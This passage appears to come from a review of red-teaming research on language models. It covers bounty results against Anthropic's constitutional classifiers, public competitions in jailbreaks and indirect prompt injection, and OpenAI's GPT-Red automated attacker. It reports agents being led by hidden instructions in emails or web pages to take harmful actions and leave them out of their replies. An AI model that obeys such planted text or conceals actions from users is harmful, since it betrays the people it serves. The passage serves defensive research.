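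If every hour of work had the same chance of success, finding no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours would put the rate below about one per 1,600 hours, with 95% confidence. But the classifiers were so strict that they would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The researchers later built a version that refused only 0.38% more traffic than the unguarded model. They tested it on automatically generated attacks but not with new human attackers.

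Nearly all of the protection against the participants' attacks came from the classifiers. The researchers gave a random tenth of the participants' questions to several versions of the system. A model trained only to be helpful gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and one with ordinary safety training to about 14%. Adding both classifiers cut the rate to 0.5%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, reports results for later designs. Participants now had eight target questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk break if it answered more than five of them in enough detail.

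| Design | Guarded model | Red-team queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with the question | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| The same idea in two stages, with a cheap first check | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

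The rate roughly halved between the first two designs, but there were only 15 breaks across both. If the designs were equally hard to break, the second would have two or fewer of those breaks about a quarter of the time. This rough calculation treats queries as independent, although one person's successful attack may lead to several others.

Any real gain between the first two designs came from letting the classifier read answers as well as questions, not from new attack data. The researchers kept the same kind of classifier and trained it the same way. Human attackers still contributed to the redesign, because extra testing of the older design had exposed two weaknesses that the new one was meant to close.

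For the third design, the researchers also changed the questions and the bounty, so its rate is not strictly comparable with the other two.

Four attacks on the first design answered all eight questions, and the people who found them reported an average discovery time of 27 hours. That average leaves out the time spent by everyone who looked and failed, so it is much shorter than the total working time per universal jailbreak and can't be compared directly with the 4,720 hours spent on the 2025 prototype.

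The attacker's skill also matters. No bounty participant got the third design to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The final design adds a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on it and found ways to break it at a lower rate than for any earlier design. It flagged only 0.05% of production traffic, so the improvement can't have come from refusing more ordinary requests.

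Some breaks are also less useful to attackers than they appear. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A weakened answer still counts the same as any other break if it passes the grading threshold.

### Public competitions

Competitions bring in many more attackers than a company's own programme. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. More than 62,000 of those attempts, or about 3.4%, made an agent violate its rules.

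The same paper also reports that, on a subset of the attacks, most models violated their rules for nearly all the target behaviours within ten queries. At a 3.4% success rate, ten independent tries would succeed at least once only about 30% of the time. The 3.4% is the average across all entrants' attempts, including every failed experiment, while the researchers built the subset test from attacks they selected from the competition. The subset result is closer to what an attacker with a collection of good attacks could expect.

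Dziemian and colleagues studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Their competition had 464 entrants, a $40,000 prize pool and 13 models, mostly from 2025. An attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave the action out of its final reply to the user.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 139 tries for an even chance of breaking Claude Opus 4.5 and about 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants did not know which model they were attacking, and each saw the models in a random order. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. These conditions make the ranking more convincing than one from separate company tests, although entrants could choose how much time to spend on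 each model.

The number of breaks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Because the models did not change, this steady rise means that attackers as a group neither ran out of ideas nor became much more efficient within a few weeks. Some stretches were steeper, probably because someone had found an effective approach. A few skilled people had a large influence. All 63 attacks in the most widely reusable group came from one person, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

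Attacks that broke strong models often worked on weak ones too, but rarely the other way round. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, the weakest open model in this test, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer would therefore learn little about a strong model's remaining failures by testing it with attacks that beat weaker models. Such attacks can still be useful for training, since Bartolo and colleagues found that questions written against a weak model helped a stronger one.

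Replaying old attacks can also exaggerate progress. Sixteen percent of the selected attacks worked against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the selection included attacks that people had developed against 2.5 Pro and none developed against 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. Many successful attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same model, because its answers vary from run to run. Some of the apparent gain would therefore occur without any new training, as with the fresh copies of question-answering models.

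These competitions do not test whether human attacks make good training data, because the models came from different companies, which do not publish their full training mixtures. Dziemian and colleagues did give each company the attacks on its own models, to help make those models more robust.

### From human attackers to automated ones

OpenAI now trains its models against attacks from another model. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that existing attack datasets, including those written by people, are too small, so models overfit to their patterns and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

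GPT-Red is a language model that learns to attack a group of other models while they learn to resist. It gets a reward for a valid attack that succeeds, and each defender gets one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. This is like dynamic data collection, with a model instead of people writing the attacks.

In a smaller experiment, the same team trained one defender against each of three attackers: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test its drafts on the defender, and one that kept learning. Training against the third produced the defender most robust to attacks kept out of training, which agrees with the 20-round NLI study. The OpenAI experiment did not use fresh human attackers in training or testing.

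The team also compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition and GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human entrants with a single attempt, and GPT-Red did far better. The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. The comparison may also depend on how they counted attempts, because GPT-Red could test drafts on the target before submitting one, while the competition counted every human test as an attempt in its published success rates.

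OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, and had used attacks from weaker predecessors since GPT-5.2. The training attacks described in the paper were therefore machine-written, although GPT-5.6 also trained on many other safety tasks, which may include human data.

After its injury project, Redwood had wanted to study whether this kind of training carries over to harder attacks. To test this, the researchers ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on material they had kept out of training, which included some datasets and all tasks in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks on each test, and up to 89% on one. These results are encouraging, but without a comparison to a version of GPT-5.6 that was not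 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, it is unclear how much of the resistance came from that training.

GPT-Red broke GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts when it made new attacks in the competition's scenarios. It broke earlier OpenAI models more often. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so an attacker that uses different methods might do better.

The test with human attacks has a different weakness, because nobody wrote those attacks to target GPT-5.6. The researchers replayed attacks from the 2025 competition on the model, and none succeeded, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapted to published defences could get past them, even where earlier tests had recorded no successful attacks.

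In OpenAI's earlier *IH-Challenge* experiment, people did adapt their attacks to the model, and they succeeded about a third as often after training. This is better evidence that training on attacks can hinder human attackers, but a model wrote those training attacks too.
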